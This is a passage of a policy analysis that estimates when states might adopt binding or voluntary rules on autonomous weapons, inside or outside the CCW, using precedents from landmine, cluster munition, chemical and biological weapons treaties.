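The experts report in 2028, and the parties could adopt a protocol that year or take a few more years. There would be ample time for drafting. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee handling the mandate, proposed 15 days of talks in both 2027 and 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

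A CCW protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it. The protocol on blinding lasers took effect after almost three years and the protocol on explosive remnants of war after three, so the table adds three years.

Løvold points out that the CCW adopted its last protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003. That protocol mainly deals with clearing up after a war, so the CCW has not restricted a weapon since it tightened its rules on mines in 1996. Russia would have to reverse itself within about two years. The Soviet Union reversed itself on germ weapons in 1971 and on inspections in 1987, so this is possible, but it held out for 19 years over gas.

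#### A non-binding text

A voluntary text is the easiest result to reach by 2028, because the United States has asked for voluntary guidelines and Russia objects mainly to new obligations. The later date comes from the American proposal for five more years of talks. A voluntary text might prepare the way for a treaty, as the Washington wording did for the Geneva Protocol three years later, or it might satisfy enough governments to end the pressure for one. The eleven guiding principles of 2019 are some evidence for the second possibility, since seven years later the same group was still arguing about whether it could use the word "shall".

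Governments can also limit themselves without an international agreement, and they can adopt and drop such policies quickly. After the United States refused to sign the cluster munition treaty, it adopted its own policy restricting which cluster munitions it would buy and use, and CNA recommends a similar approach to autonomous weapons. In 2017, the Pentagon dropped its deadline for giving up the less reliable cluster munitions.

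#### A treaty outside the CCW

Support is wide enough for a negotiation. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in a UN committee for the CCW to "advance to negotiations", with five against and nine abstaining. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries that favour a binding instrument, more than signed the landmine treaty in 1997. There is also an obvious group to lead the work. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand are among the seven governments that pushed for a one-year negotiation, and all four helped lead the talks on cluster munitions.

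Canada issued its invitation five months after the CCW failed to ban mines, and Norway held its first meeting three months after the CCW failed on cluster munitions. At the same pace, a breakaway conference would take place in the first half of 2027. The new mandate makes this less likely, because hesitant governments can say they should wait for the experts to finish. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that a process like Norway's depends on whether the 2027–28 talks produce anything meaningful and whether supporters have the will to act.

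Canada's landmine talks took 14 months and Norway's cluster munition talks took 22. If talks on autonomous weapons start at the end of 2028 and take about as long, governments would sign a treaty in 2030. The table adds two years because autonomous weapons are harder to define than mines. Talks through the UN General Assembly could be just as quick. The Assembly voted in December 2016 to negotiate a nuclear weapons ban, and a text was ready by July 2017. The landmine treaty entered into force 15 months after signing, and the cluster munitions treaty after 20.

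#### No text until a disaster

The history of chemical weapons gives two examples of how long a treaty can take after a disaster, though it cannot predict when a disaster involving autonomous weapons might happen. Ten years passed between the gas attack at Ypres and the Geneva Protocol, and a little under five between the gassing of Halabja in March 1988 and the signing of the CWC. One likely reason for the difference is that negotiators already had a draft treaty in 1988 but not in 1915. The elements that the experts agreed in September 2026 could serve as such a draft for autonomous weapons, even if governments ignore them for now.

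However, the comparison overstates how much disasters contribute to treaties. The Soviet Union had accepted challenge inspections seven months before Halabja, and the Cold War was ending. Italy's gas attacks in Ethiopia shocked many people but led to no treaty.

In August 2026 the UN and the ICRC could not confirm that anyone had ever used a weapon that targets people without human intervention, according to *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* (Burkhalter, 2026). Governments might therefore also spend years arguing over whether a disaster had involved one.

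### What could shorten or lengthen the gaps

Agreement among the great powers would probably shorten the gaps the most. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their gas stocks in June 1990, and governments signed the CWC 31 months later. According to Bot Mutiny, the American delegation said at the November conference that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons that week, but the delegation remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty. An understanding between the United States and China would leave Russia's veto in the CCW in place, but it would make a treaty outside the CCW much more valuable, since neither country joined the landmine or cluster munition treaties. CNA found that the three powers usually make the same choice, so Russia might then follow, but the finding is equally consistent with all three staying out.

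Military reliance has the opposite effect, and it grows while the talks go on. Deen cites a New York Times report that drones have made tanks and armoured carriers largely obsolete at the front in Ukraine. Most of those drones have pilots, so this is not evidence that autonomous targeting is useful. But an army needs a drone force to adopt autonomous targeting, and a government that has built one will not want to rule out adding it through a software update. Campaigners found retired generals to say that mines were not worth keeping, but they would have trouble finding many to say the same about drones.

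Weak verification probably lengthens the gap between a binding rule and inspections more than it lengthens the others. None of the paths above leads to inspections. Suppose a binding rule came into force between 2031 and 2035 and governments then began work on inspections. If that work took the nine to thirteen years that the CWC needed, inspectors would start in the 2040s. The germ weapons treaty, which still has no means of verification fifty-five years after its negotiators finished, is a reason to expect a longer gap. Mathews writes in *Reflections of a negotiator on the BTWC Ad Hoc Group* that several states regretted this omission as soon as the negotiations ended in September 1971.
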